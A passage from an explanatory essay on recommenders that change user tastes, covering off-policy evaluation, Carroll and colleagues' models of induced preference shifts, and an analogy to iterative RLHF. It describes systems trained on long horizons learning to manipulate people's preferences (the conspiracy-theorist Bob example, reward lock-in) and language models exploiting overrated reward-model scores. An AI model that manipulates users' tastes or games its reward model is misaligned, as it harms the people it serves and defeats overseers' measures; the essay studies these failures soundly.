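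The researchers tested DANCER itself on a simulation because no suitable public dataset combined randomly assigned items with dates spread over a long period. They fitted a model to MovieLens and used it to fill in every user's rating of every film at every age of the film. They then revealed about 2 per cent of the training ratings, with the chance of revealing a rating depending on the film's age. Among models that let ratings vary with age, the mean squared error on films the users had not rated was 0.134 without weights, 0.109 with static weights and 0.105 with DANCER's time-specific weights.

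Most of that improvement came from using any weights at all. Letting the predictions change with age mattered even more, since a model that assumed fixed tastes had an error of 0.153 even with time-specific weights. The test also somewhat favoured the winning method, because the simulated ratings came from the same kind of model that the method uses.

For the two songs, time-specific weights would give 0.50 and 0.60 for the first period and 0.70 and 0.55 for the second, which is better than the pooled answer. But Huang and colleagues take each period's ratings as given. In their notation, a rating depends on the user, the film and the period, but not on what the user saw before. Their method can track a change in tastes, but it can't measure how much of the change exposure caused.

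A more recent variant, TIPS, comes closer to the problem. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) present it in *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring*, which deals with recommenders that predict a person's next choice from the order of earlier ones. They acknowledge that earlier recommendations may influence later actions. TIPS has no record of exposure, so it infers what else a person probably saw when they clicked on something. It assumes that the service was also likely to show a similar item, a popular item, and the same item at a slightly different moment. From these inferences it estimates the chance of exposure at each moment, then divides each click's weight by that chance. It also reduces the weight of clicks that followed a long gap.

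Adding TIPS to a standard attention-based recommender raised the share of tests in which the person's actual next choice was among the top ten suggestions, by about 2 to 7 percentage points on four datasets of films, music and books. But TIPS is designed to imitate a situation in which every item has the same chance of exposure now. The test also concerns the present, because each next choice in the data was made by a person with their actual history. Predicting that choice well is no evidence about what the person would have chosen after a different history.

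Forecasting methods can have the same gap. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well a policy will do on a future date by giving extra weight to past data from similar dates. To forecast a weekend, for example, the method could use only weekend records and count each one 3.5 times, since weekends make up two sevenths of the week. This would suit the Christmas song. In the paper's model, though, responses depend on the date and not on earlier recommendations, so the method covers only passive change.

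### Weighting the whole history

There is a good reply to the argument so far. It assumed that every listener in the second log had the same heavy exposure to A, but a random policy gives different listeners different histories. A few will have heard a balanced mix by luck, and their clicks are evidence about what balanced exposure does. Trajectory weighting uses this evidence by reweighting whole histories instead of single showings:

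weight = product over steps 1 to t of (probability of the choice under the new policy / probability under the logging policy)

Epidemiologists use the same idea to study treatments that change over time. In *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020) describe a hypothetical cohort of 15,000 people who may receive a treatment at each of two times. A health condition measured in between is less common among people who had the first treatment, and it affects who gets the second. A recommender has the same structure, because one recommendation affects a person's behaviour, which affects the next recommendation.

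If nobody in this cohort received any treatment, 66 per cent would have the outcome. Among the 3,990 people who went untreated both times, only 39 per cent had the outcome, because most of them did not have the condition. Weighting by the whole history corrects this by dividing the number of outcomes in each group by that group's chance of going untreated both times. That chance was 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for people who developed the condition without the first treatment, and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for those who did not develop it. The outcome occurred in 567 untreated people with the condition and 1,008 without it, so the weighted total is 567 / 0.07 + 1,008 / 0.56 = 8,100 + 1,800 = 9,900, which is 66 per cent of 15,000.

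So weighting can, in principle, recover what would have happened after a different history. Shinozaki and Suzuki list three conditions:

- **Consistency:** a person's recorded response is the one they would have had if somebody had assigned them that same history. This could fail if hearing a song by choice affects people differently from hearing it because the service played it.
- **Positivity:** every choice in the history of interest had some chance of happening at each step. A service that never plays B after three plays of A leaves no evidence about histories in which it does.
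- **Sequential exchangeability:** at each step, among people with the same recorded past, those who got one option would have responded to any given history in the same way on average as those who got the other. A recommender that picks at random, with probabilities it records, satisfies this by design. When people also find songs through friends or searches, it may not hold.

Trajectory weighting does not require measuring people's tastes or modelling how they change. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) stress in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that it remains valid when important facts about the situation are hidden. That makes it attractive here, since nobody can observe a listener's tastes directly.

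### What ten steps cost

Weighting is difficult because it needs so much data. Suppose each listener has ten showings from the 0.9/0.1 logging policy, and the engineer wants to know what they would click after ten showings from a policy that picks each song half the time. The even policy gives about 25 per cent of listeners exactly five showings of each song. The logging policy gives that mix to only about 0.15 per cent, so each of those listeners has a weight of about 165. About 35 per cent of listeners hear only A, each with a weight of 0.003. Someone who heard only B would have a weight of nearly ten million.

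The average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight shows how unequal the weights are. At each step, as in the previous section, A's weight is 0.56 and B's is 5. The first occurs 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. The mean squared weight is therefore

0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² ≈ 2.78

As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of records by the mean squared weight gives the number of unweighted records that would be equally informative. For a single step, the log is about as informative as an unweighted log a third of its size, which is tolerable. But the weights multiply across steps, so over ten steps the mean squared weight is 2.78¹⁰, or about 27,000. The histories of a million listeners are then about as informative as those of 37 people who had received the even policy. Over twenty steps, the mean squared weight is about 750 million.

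*Breaking the Curse of Horizon (2018)* takes its title from this problem. Guo and colleagues prove that the mean squared error can grow in proportion to 2^H, where H is the number of steps. Self-normalisation helped a lot in the single-step examples, but they prove that the number of histories it requires can still grow at the same rate.

There are several ways to reduce the mean squared weight, but each has a drawback. If only the last three showings affect a listener's response, the engineer can ignore the earlier ones, and the mean squared weight falls to 2.78³, or about 21. This is the middle case of Bojinov and colleagues, and the estimate will be biased if earlier showings do affect the response. Guo and colleagues show that the mean squared weight also falls if both policies make fewer decisions. A service that chose a song once and played it five times in a row would make two choices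 in ten showings, for a mean squared weight of about 7.7, but its log would contain no histories in which the song changed more often than every five showings.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* proposes weighting the situations a policy leads to instead of the paths it takes to reach them, which avoids the long product. But the method needs data on those situations, which in a recommender include the listener's current tastes. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that with a finite number of steps, weighting situations is not guaranteed to reduce the variance. The same is true of the common approach of shortening the product by weighting each response only by the choices up to that point.

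If the alternative policy shows A 80 per cent of the time instead of 90, the mean squared weight is only 1.11 per step and 2.9 over ten steps. Engineers can therefore learn quite a lot from logs about slightly different histories, but very little about the very different ones that matter most when people worry that a recommender has changed what everyone wants.

A service could create the missing histories by giving 1 per cent of its million listeners the even policy from the start. It would then have 10,000 balanced histories instead of the equivalent of 37. The experiment would have to run for as long as tastes take to form, and it couldn't undo anything that happened before it began. The listeners might also pick up tastes from friends outside the experiment.

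### Assuming that change follows a fixed rule

Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, divides the record into episodes, such as days or weeks. A policy's performance can change from one episode to the next, but they assume that the rule governing these changes stays the same, which lets them avoid most of the long product.

Let J_i(π) be the expected reward of policy π in episode i. In the simplest version of the assumption, the probability of each possible value of J_{i+1}(π) depends only on J_i(π) and the policy the system used during episode i. It doesn't depend on when the episode occurs or how performance reached its current level. A more general version lets the next value depend on several past values.

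In one example, a robot can do a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the next day's reward for both. If each day of running cut later rewards by 1 per cent, after 23 days running would earn less than the 8 that walking earned at the start. A method that assumes the decline happens whatever the robot does would keep recommending running, because running still earns more than walking on any given day, and the damage would get worse. A recommender that assumes people's tastes change independently of its recommendations could make the same mistake.

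OPEN applies weighting twice. It first estimates how the policy of interest would have performed in each past episode, under the conditions at the time. Fitting a trend to these estimates would be misleading, because the old policy caused the changes between episodes. If the robot had mostly run, for example, the estimates for walking would get worse over time, even though walking causes no damage. OPEN therefore weights each episode again to estimate how performance would have changed if the policy of interest had been in use.

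The method then fits a curve that predicts each episode's performance from the previous episode's, and applies it repeatedly to forecast future performance. Errors in the estimates would make the link between episodes look weaker than it is, so OPEN uses still earlier estimates to filter out some of the noise.

In the simplest version, each weight covers only two neighbouring episodes. With two showings per episode, each weight is a product of at most four ratios. For the two songs, the mean squared weight is then about 60, whether the full record has ten showings or ten thousand. Covering two episodes at a time is enough because the assumption lets every pair serve as evidence about the same rule.

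Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in simulations of diabetes treatment, air ambulances, the robot and a car whose engine wears out, but none of the tests involved a recommender. OPEN generally predicted future performance better than both a method that ignored change and one that allowed only for passive change. Its estimates could still have high variance when change was fast.

The assumption can also fail without warning. Chandak and colleagues describe a motor that deteriorates with no visible effect until the day it breaks, so its past performance can't be used to predict the failure. The same problem would arise with a listener who grows bored but keeps clicking out of habit, then cancels the subscription. OPEN also provides no confidence intervals, and its designers say that using it as it stands in safety-critical settings would be irresponsible. It forecasts a policy's total reward,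 which for the music service would be the number of clicks under balanced showings, not how much listeners would like each song.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to predict the preferences themselves. They train a neural network on past interactions to estimate a user's current preferences from everything the system has shown and everything the user has chosen. To predict the effects of a new policy, they have the policy pick a list, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat. In simulations, this predicted preferences almost as well as a method that was given the true rule for how preferences changed.

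The approach assumes that the designers know how preferences lead to choices, since the network has access only to the choices. It also needs past data from varied policies. If every earlier policy showed mostly A, the network has to extrapolate to balanced histories, and it will produce a prediction even if the data don't support one. Trajectory weighting is less convenient, but its enormous variance at least shows the engineer how little evidence there is.

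### Three separate questions

Arguments about what a recommender should learn often combine three separate questions. One is what people want now. Of the two songs, they prefer A, by 0.70 to 0.55, and ordinary weighting can recover that preference from the second log.

Another question is what people would want after different exposure. After balanced exposure, the answer is B, by 0.60 to 0.50. Finding this answer requires logs with enough variation in people's histories, an experiment, or an assumption about how tastes change. The answer also depends on which alternative exposure is meant, so "what people would otherwise have wanted" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the alternative. It could be equal showings, never having heard either song, or having heard only what friends played.

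Which of these tastes should count when the service decides what to play is a question of values, so two people could agree on every click rate in the example and still disagree about it. One might say that listeners now enjoy A, that people acquire most of their tastes through exposure of some kind, and that the service should play what they like. The other might say that the service created the demand it is now meeting, and that it shouldn't treat the result as the listeners' own judgement. A rule of maximising clicks would favour A, because 0.70 is more than 0.60, but adopting that rule assumes that the listeners' current tastes are the ones that should count.

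## Whose tastes does training count once the system can change them?

When a recommender is trained to maximise clicks, the tastes it favours depend on the period over which training counts them. If the songs people hear change what they like, the choices that maximise the next click may differ from those that maximise clicks over a year.

### Giving up clicks now to get more later

Recommenders have traditionally been myopic, meaning that they maximise only the next response. Companies have increasingly trained them to maximise the sum of the next response and later ones, usually with reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues, whose 2022 method for predicting preferences is described in the previous section, mention such work at YouTube and Meta.

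Suppose the music service has correctly estimated its listeners' click rates as 0.50 for song A and 0.60 for song B. A myopic version, which considers only the next play, always plays B. But suppose 100 plays of A would permanently raise a listener's click rate for it from 0.50 to 0.70. Compared with playing only B, playing only A loses 10 clicks over the first 100 plays and then gains one click every ten plays, so it breaks even at the 200th play. Over 1,000 plays, A gets 50 + 630 = 680 clicks and B gets 600. Training to maximise total clicks over 1,000 plays therefore favours a policy that first makes listeners easier to please.

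A recommender can learn to change a listener's tastes without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning tries different choices and strengthens the ones that led to higher total reward. Changing the listener's tastes can raise this total, and training does not distinguish that from other ways of raising it.

The incentive depends on how much exposure changes people. If 100 plays raised A's click rate only to 0.58, A would never be worth playing. If they raised it to 0.61, A would break even after 1,100 plays, provided the change lasted. In the video experiments described earlier, opinions changed little after one session, so the gains from changing people may often be small, at least in politics.

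Carroll and colleagues cite several earlier papers for the argument, including Krueger and colleagues (2020) and Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021). They also suggest why some tastes would be more profitable than others. The service may have more content that satisfies those tastes, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones.

Krueger and colleagues argued for keeping systems myopic, which removes any incentive to give up a click today to make a listener more compliant next month. But a myopic system can still change tastes as a side effect. If listeners had initially clicked A 61 per cent of the time, the myopic service would have played A constantly and made them fonder of it. The Oracle in Jiang and colleagues' simulation was also myopic and had the same effect. When changing tastes increases total reward, long-horizon training pushes a system towards the simulation's Optimal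 Oracle, which picked items by how much they would change the user.

Myopic training can also be worse for people than training with a longer horizon. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks now but leaves people disillusioned with the service. A myopic system shows clickbait every time, because the later loss of trust doesn't affect its score. A system with a longer horizon would avoid it, and this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

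It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose engineers train ten myopic recommenders, run each for three months and keep the one with the highest total viewing time. None had an incentive to change people's tastes, but the selection favours any that happened to change them in ways that increased viewing time.

### One person, several reward functions

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions change the state, and a reward function R that scores each step. The best policy has the highest expected total score. The reward function stays the same throughout, an assumption that fits people less well than board games because people's tastes can change.

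Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper replaces the single reward function with a family of them. A Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, is a list of five things:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Here θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how they judge an action, such as their preferences, beliefs or mood. The set of all such states is Θ. For a music service, an action is playing a song, and θ includes the listener's tastes. The rule T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) gives the probability of each next situation and cognitive state, given the current ones and the action, so the system's actions can change both.

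Each reward function R_θ scores every action, including those the system takes when the person is in a different cognitive state. This lets the model represent someone who objects today to a manipulation they would enjoy tomorrow.

The paper's main example is a man called Bob. At each step, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. His two reward functions disagree about both actions:

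| Action | Score by Bob's natural tastes | Score by Bob's tastes as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracies | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy content, even if he later becomes a believer, while Bob the believer always wants to see it, even if he later stops believing. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

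One way to choose a policy is to score each step by the tastes Bob has at that step:

U = Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning in effect use it, because each click reflects the person's tastes at the time. When the system first shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he is in his natural state, so the step scores −100. He then becomes a believer, and each later conspiracy theory scores +100.

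| Number of steps | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

When the interaction lasts three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start. His objection subtracts 100 points only once, so the reward from enough steps in which he is satisfied will always outweigh it.

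Bob's case is extreme, but Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result. It covers any finite DR-MDP with two reward functions in which actions have deterministic effects and the change in the person is permanent. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best long-run average without it, every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. The two-song example has this form, with averages of 0.70 after the change and 0.60 without it. The result gives no bound on how long the horizon must be. If the reward lost in making the change takes longer to recover than the period a company trains on, the incentive never appears.

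Carroll and colleagues use the word "incentive" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. In their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's reward functions develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. A myopic system that shows clickbait therefore has an incentive to influence people, even though it gains nothing from their later disillusionment. The definition identifies objectives that lead to changes in people, but it doesn't distinguish changes that the training rewards from side effects.

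### Holding people to their first answer

Developers could avoid rewarding the change in Bob by scoring every step with his initial tastes, θ₀. If Bob starts in his natural state, the best policy is then to do nothing, which seems right. Scoring that ignores later tastes appears to give a system no incentive to change them.

But suppose that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his reward function. Showing him conspiracy theories then scores +100 at every step. If he loses interest by chance, the system still uses his old tastes to score what it shows him, so the highest-scoring policy is to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot whose developers learn what a user, Charlie, wants during a period when Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even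 if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

Retraining may not help. When the developers ask Bob again next year, he is still a believer, partly because of what the system showed him in the meantime, and he says he wants more of the same. The new data accurately record his tastes, so correcting for exposure bias would not change the answer.

Scoring by initial tastes can also move people away from those tastes. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that scores every step by this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still scores by his original ambition. Each step now scores −10 by his current tastes, and one can construct similar examples with scores as low as one likes.

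### Adding tastes to the state

An engineer might object that none of this requires a new formalism, because an ordinary MDP can include the person's tastes, θ, in its state, just as it can include the time of day. The reward function R(s_t, θ_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}) then stays fixed, although its value depends on the person's tastes at the time.

This works as mathematics, but the engineer still has to choose the reward values. When the system shows natural Bob his first conspiracy theory, his score for it changes from −100 at the start of the step to +100 at the end. Entering −100 means using the tastes Bob has before the step, and doing this at every step produces the real-time reward. The formalism equally allows +100 or an average of the two.

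Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can express any rule for scoring a person's whole history. They put the full history into the state, set the reward to zero at every step but the last, and make the last reward the rule's score. The real-time rule and the initial-tastes rule both fit this format, so the format gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The scores alone may not be enough to answer the question either. The paper has a second example with the same scores and effects as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, a nudge scores −100 and being left alone scores 10. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even on days when she will be too tired to welcome them.

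Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would want the trainer to nudge Diana. But any rule that uses only the scores and the effects of actions must treat the two cases the same way, so any reason to treat them differently must come from outside the model. One objection is that the model leaves too much out, since conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that better information would help, but they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant and express it as rewards. Some people would also disagree with nudging Diana, who may be right to want some peace.

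### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which tastes should score each step.

| Objective | Tastes that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Favours changing people whenever it pays later |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so influence is even easier to justify |
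| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Can lock people in or lead them to a life they dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | Gives no credit for helping people to develop better tastes, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current tastes, but only policies that leave the development of tastes unchanged are allowed | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
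| Myopic reward | Current tastes, one step at a time | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of tastes that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to choose, and can still move people away from those tastes |
| ParetoUD | Every set of tastes the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD, which the paper introduces along with the constrained objective, allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function in Θ, each of which represents a possible version of the person. Among the allowed policies, the system must use one that can't be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. The system can therefore influence the person, but only in ways that every version would accept.

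If Bob starts in his natural state and the interaction lasts at least three steps, the real-time and final rewards both favour showing him conspiracies. The final reward favours this even when there is only one step, because Bob approves afterwards. Five of the other objectives favour leaving him alone, and the privileged reward depends on which version of Bob the designers trust. Diana's case has the same numbers, so the five objectives that protect Bob also leave her on the couch.

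Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often. A designer with a narrow product, such as an exercise app whose users have all signed up for nudges, could reasonably pick an objective that suits it. Choosing is hardest for open-ended services such as social media, where the same system may affect people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and no single objective is likely to handle every case well.

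The paper's outlook is still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count when preferences change. A good teacher changes what students enjoy, and few students complain. The comparison is less reassuring for recommenders, because a teacher can usually see when a student is unhappy with the change, while a recommender may have only click data.

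### Penalising departures from natural tastes

Several of these objectives compare what the system does with what would have happened without it. That is hard to define for a music service, because the listener might have used the radio, a friend's suggestions or a competing service instead. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a practical substitute. They would ideally like to know how a person's preferences would develop if the person had access to the whole catalogue and could take it all in. No one can do that, so they use a recommender that picks items at random and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

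Their method uses the neural network from the previous section to predict how each user's tastes would develop under the new recommender and under the random one. It then scores the items the user picks from the new recommender by the user's tastes at that point, by their initial tastes and by their natural tastes. Training maximises the sum of the three scores with equal weights, so a system scores lower for engagement that depends on having changed people. In the 2024 paper's terms, this is the sum of the real-time, initial and natural shifts rewards. Carroll and colleagues describe it as hedging their bets about which one is right.

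Suppose random plays would leave tastes unchanged in the two-song example. Playing A to a listener who has come to like it then scores 0.70 by current tastes and 0.50 by each of the other two sets of tastes, for a total of 1.70. Playing B to a listener whose tastes have not changed scores 0.60 by all three, for a total of 1.80. The penalty therefore removes the advantage of making listeners fonder of A.

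Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Each user's preferences are represented by a direction on a circle, as is each item, and users get more value from items whose directions are closer to their own. The users follow a model from economics in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy. Users choose less randomly at two points on the circle than elsewhere, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there.

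The table gives total scores over a user's whole history, averaged across 1,000 histories. The researchers trained and scored these systems with access to the true rule for how preferences change.

| Score | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
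| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system did 35 per cent worse than the myopic one on the summed score, and the myopic one did 40 per cent worse than the penalised long-horizon system. The unpenalised long-horizon system got the most engagement, but it concentrated users in one region, far from where they had started, and what they chose there had no value by their initial tastes. The myopic system moved people in the same way, but much less.

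The penalised system's high sum is expected, because its training maximised exactly that sum. The difference between the myopic and unpenalised long-horizon systems is more informative, since neither trained on the initial or natural tastes. Even this difference shows only what can happen, because Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing users would increase the system's reward. They note that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

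The penalty also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this loss as slight, but it is about 30 per cent. A company that earns its money from engagement would need a strong reason, or a legal obligation, to accept that.

A real company wouldn't know the true rule for how tastes change, so the researchers repeated the test with the learned network in its place. The penalised system still did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. When they also used the network to score the systems, its estimate for the penalised system was close to the truth, at 15.15, but its estimate for the unpenalised system was 7.17, more than twice the true score. The network ranked the two correctly but badly underestimated the harm from the worse one. An engineer who used it to check a single new recommender against a fixed standard could be falsely reassured.

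The designers' assumption about how tastes lead to choices may also be wrong. Christoph Trattner, who studies news recommenders, points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026) that someone may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true. If the assumed rule treats every finished video as enjoyment, the network will record fear as a taste. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a somewhat incorrect rule, it still estimated preferences well. They also found that a worse rule made the network's predictions of choices less accurate, and engineers can observe that drop in accuracy. But two rules can predict the same choices from different motives, and choices alone can't show which rule is right.

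Random recommendations are not neutral either. In the simulation, the random recommender also moved people's tastes, but towards the point on the circle opposite the one the other systems favoured. What a random recommender shows people depends on the catalogue. If a music service has nine pop songs for every jazz song, random plays will be 90 per cent pop, as lopsided as the service's original treatment of A and B. Picking a genre at random first would give a different baseline, and so would copying what people hear from their friends. Each baseline would produce different "natural" tastes and a different penalty.

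Finally, the penalty treats good and bad changes alike. Under the sum used above, an acquired taste for A is worth more than an unchanged taste for B only if the click rate for A rises past 0.80. That threshold is the same whether the service wore the listener down or introduced them to music they will love for the rest of their life. Carroll and colleagues accept this because they find it easier to list a few changes that are probably safe than to define which changes are good. That may be sensible for a service that could radicalise people, but it would be odd for one whose customers hope to discover new music.

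### Asking people directly

A service could ask users which of their tastes should count instead of inferring it. On 13 October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests and give feedback in their own words. Trattner reports that recommendations can change within the same session, but that Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals. Users can also edit a list of interests that Facebook generates from their past actions. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that topics users add get extra weight for a limited period.

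Written requests can supply information that clicks don't. Someone who read about an illness for two weeks because a friend was having tests can tell the service that the interest is over. According to *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, written profiles of users' preferences gave much better predictions than collaborative filtering when the system had little history, and remained competitive as the history grew. But a profile that predicts clicks well doesn't help a company decide what to do when people's written requests conflict with their clicks.

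Suppose a reader asks for fewer disaster videos and more local news. The service predicts a click rate of 0.40 for disaster videos and 0.30 for local news. To carry out the request, it subtracts 0.15 from the score of every disaster video, which lowers the score to 0.25 and puts disaster videos below local news. Then there is an earthquake, and the reader watches several videos about it. Those clicks raise the predicted click rate for disaster videos to 0.50 and their score to 0.35, so they return to the top of the feed even though the reader never withdrew the request.

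A complete exclusion has a different weakness. If the service shows the reader no disaster videos for six months, it records no responses to them, and its estimate of 0.40 doesn't change. When the exclusion ends, the videos come back, even if the reader lost interest long ago. This is exposure bias again, caused by the reader's own request. The service could avoid it by treating the request as lasting evidence about the reader's tastes instead of a temporary filter.

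Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, so a click wouldn't override it. A milder request to see less of something could adapt to the user's behaviour. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 guidelines on protecting minors similarly recommend that feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects.

The rule works well for the earthquake but is less help in another example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper. Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her some. Both instructions are deliberate, and she meant the first to override requests like the second. An assistant that always followed the newest instruction would make it impossible for people to commit themselves in advance, which they sometimes want to do, but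 one that always followed the first would never let Alice change her mind.

Companies can also decline to follow a user's request, or try and fail. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) presents a recommender that optimises for both engagement and requests in ordinary language, and describes the ability to balance the two as essential. The company sets that balance, so a request may still have little effect. *SteerEval* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether recommenders based on written profiles can follow users' instructions, although earlier tests had some success with well-known attributes of items. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter trying the topic controls added snowboarding, and the first clip shown was tagged as snowboarding but was about freestyle skiing. A request to see fewer ads produced an error message.

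A service that followed every instruction perfectly might still be following wishes it had helped to create. If Bob the conspiracy theorist could type in what he wanted, he would ask for more conspiracy theories. Anyone who edits a list of interests compiled from their past behaviour has a milder version of the same problem, because the list reflects what the service chose to show them. People also can't ask for a kind of music they have never come across.

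A long randomised experiment of the kind described earlier could measure part of this effect if the researchers also asked people in each group what they would like to see. It wouldn't show which group's wishes deserve more respect.

Listeners can say how they want their tastes to change in a request, but not in a click. For example, a listener can write, "Help me get into jazz." A myopic system would drop jazz after the first few skipped songs, and the 2022 penalty would count the listener's growing fondness for it as a departure from natural tastes. Reward functions in the 2024 framework can't directly express such a wish either, because they score actions rather than changes in tastes. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending them to score these changes too. A service could then distinguish a listener who asked to acquire a taste from one who acquired it without being consulted, although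 something the service played may have prompted the request.

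## Does the same loop arise when language models are trained on human feedback?

The same loop arises in iterative RLHF, because the answers people judge depend on what earlier rounds trained the reward model to score highly. The table matches the parts of this loop to those of a recommender's loop.

| Recommender | Iterative RLHF |
|---|---|
| User and context | Prompt |
| Item in the catalogue | Answer the model could write |
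| Logging policy | Model that wrote the answers people compared |
| Exposure | An answer's appearance in a comparison |
| Click | Judgement that one answer is better than another |
| Estimate of users' tastes | Reward model |
| Retraining on the new log | New round of comparisons, reward modelling and reinforcement learning |

A recommender can list and score the items in its catalogue, but a prompt has too many possible answers for that, so the language model has to learn to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This training favours any high-scoring answer, including those the reward model overrates.

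This section assumes that people's preferences stay fixed, so any failure must come from the two models and the data that passes between them.

### Why developers retrain the reward model

In the simplest form of RLHF, people compare answers from the initial model, and developers train a reward model once on those comparisons. As the language model learns to score higher on the reward model, its answers become less like the ones people compared. The score keeps rising, but the quality people see levels off or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

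*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. A reward model is an approximation, and the settings that best fit the initial language model's answers generally don't best fit a later model's. Suppose people prefer longer summaries up to 100 words but dislike summaries longer than that. If the initial model writes between 30 and 80 words, the rule "longer is better" fits every comparison, however many the developers collect. A language model trained on that rule may end up writing 300-word summaries.

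Iterative RLHF deals with this by asking people about the 300-word summaries. But new judgements cost money, and retraining a large reward model at every step takes a lot of computing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an update that takes less computing. It feeds the language model's internal states, which carry some information about which answers people prefer, into the reward model and retrains only a small part of that model. The method raised win rates on a chatbot test by 5.2 to 8.0 per cent. But its new training pairs consist of the answers that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest, with no person involved. If the reward model wrongly scores the 300-word summary highest, that mistake becomes the training label. A recommender makes a similar mistake when it counts items it never showed as refused because nobody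 clicked on them.

### A reward model that is right about everything it sees

Fresh and honest judgements may not be enough either. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a case in which the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. A version of this case with a single number shows how the loop goes wrong.

Let y be the amount of detail in an answer. People like some detail but not too much, and the true value of an answer is

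U(y) = 10 × e^(−0.3(y − 2)²)

which peaks at 10 when y is 2. The reward model can only give w points per unit of detail, so its score is w × y. The language model chooses the y that maximises w × y − 0.1y², where the second term is the penalty for moving away from its initial behaviour at y = 0. The best choice is y = 5w. To keep the example simple, people report the true value of each answer instead of comparing two, and retraining adjusts w to bring the score closer to that value.

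When w reaches 0.4, the language model writes answers with y = 2, which are the best possible. Their true value is 10, but the reward model scores them at only 0.8. Retraining corrects this underestimate in the only way it can, by giving more points for detail, and the language model then adds more detail. The process stops at y ≈ 3.96, where the true value and the score are both about 3.1.

The reward model now scores the answers in its newest data exactly right, but it scores the best answer at 1.6 instead of 10. The podcast recommender in the first section was also right only about what it showed, but a little exploration would have corrected it. Here, exploration would make things worse, because a few answers with y = 2 would receive high marks, w would rise to fit them, and the language model would add still more detail.

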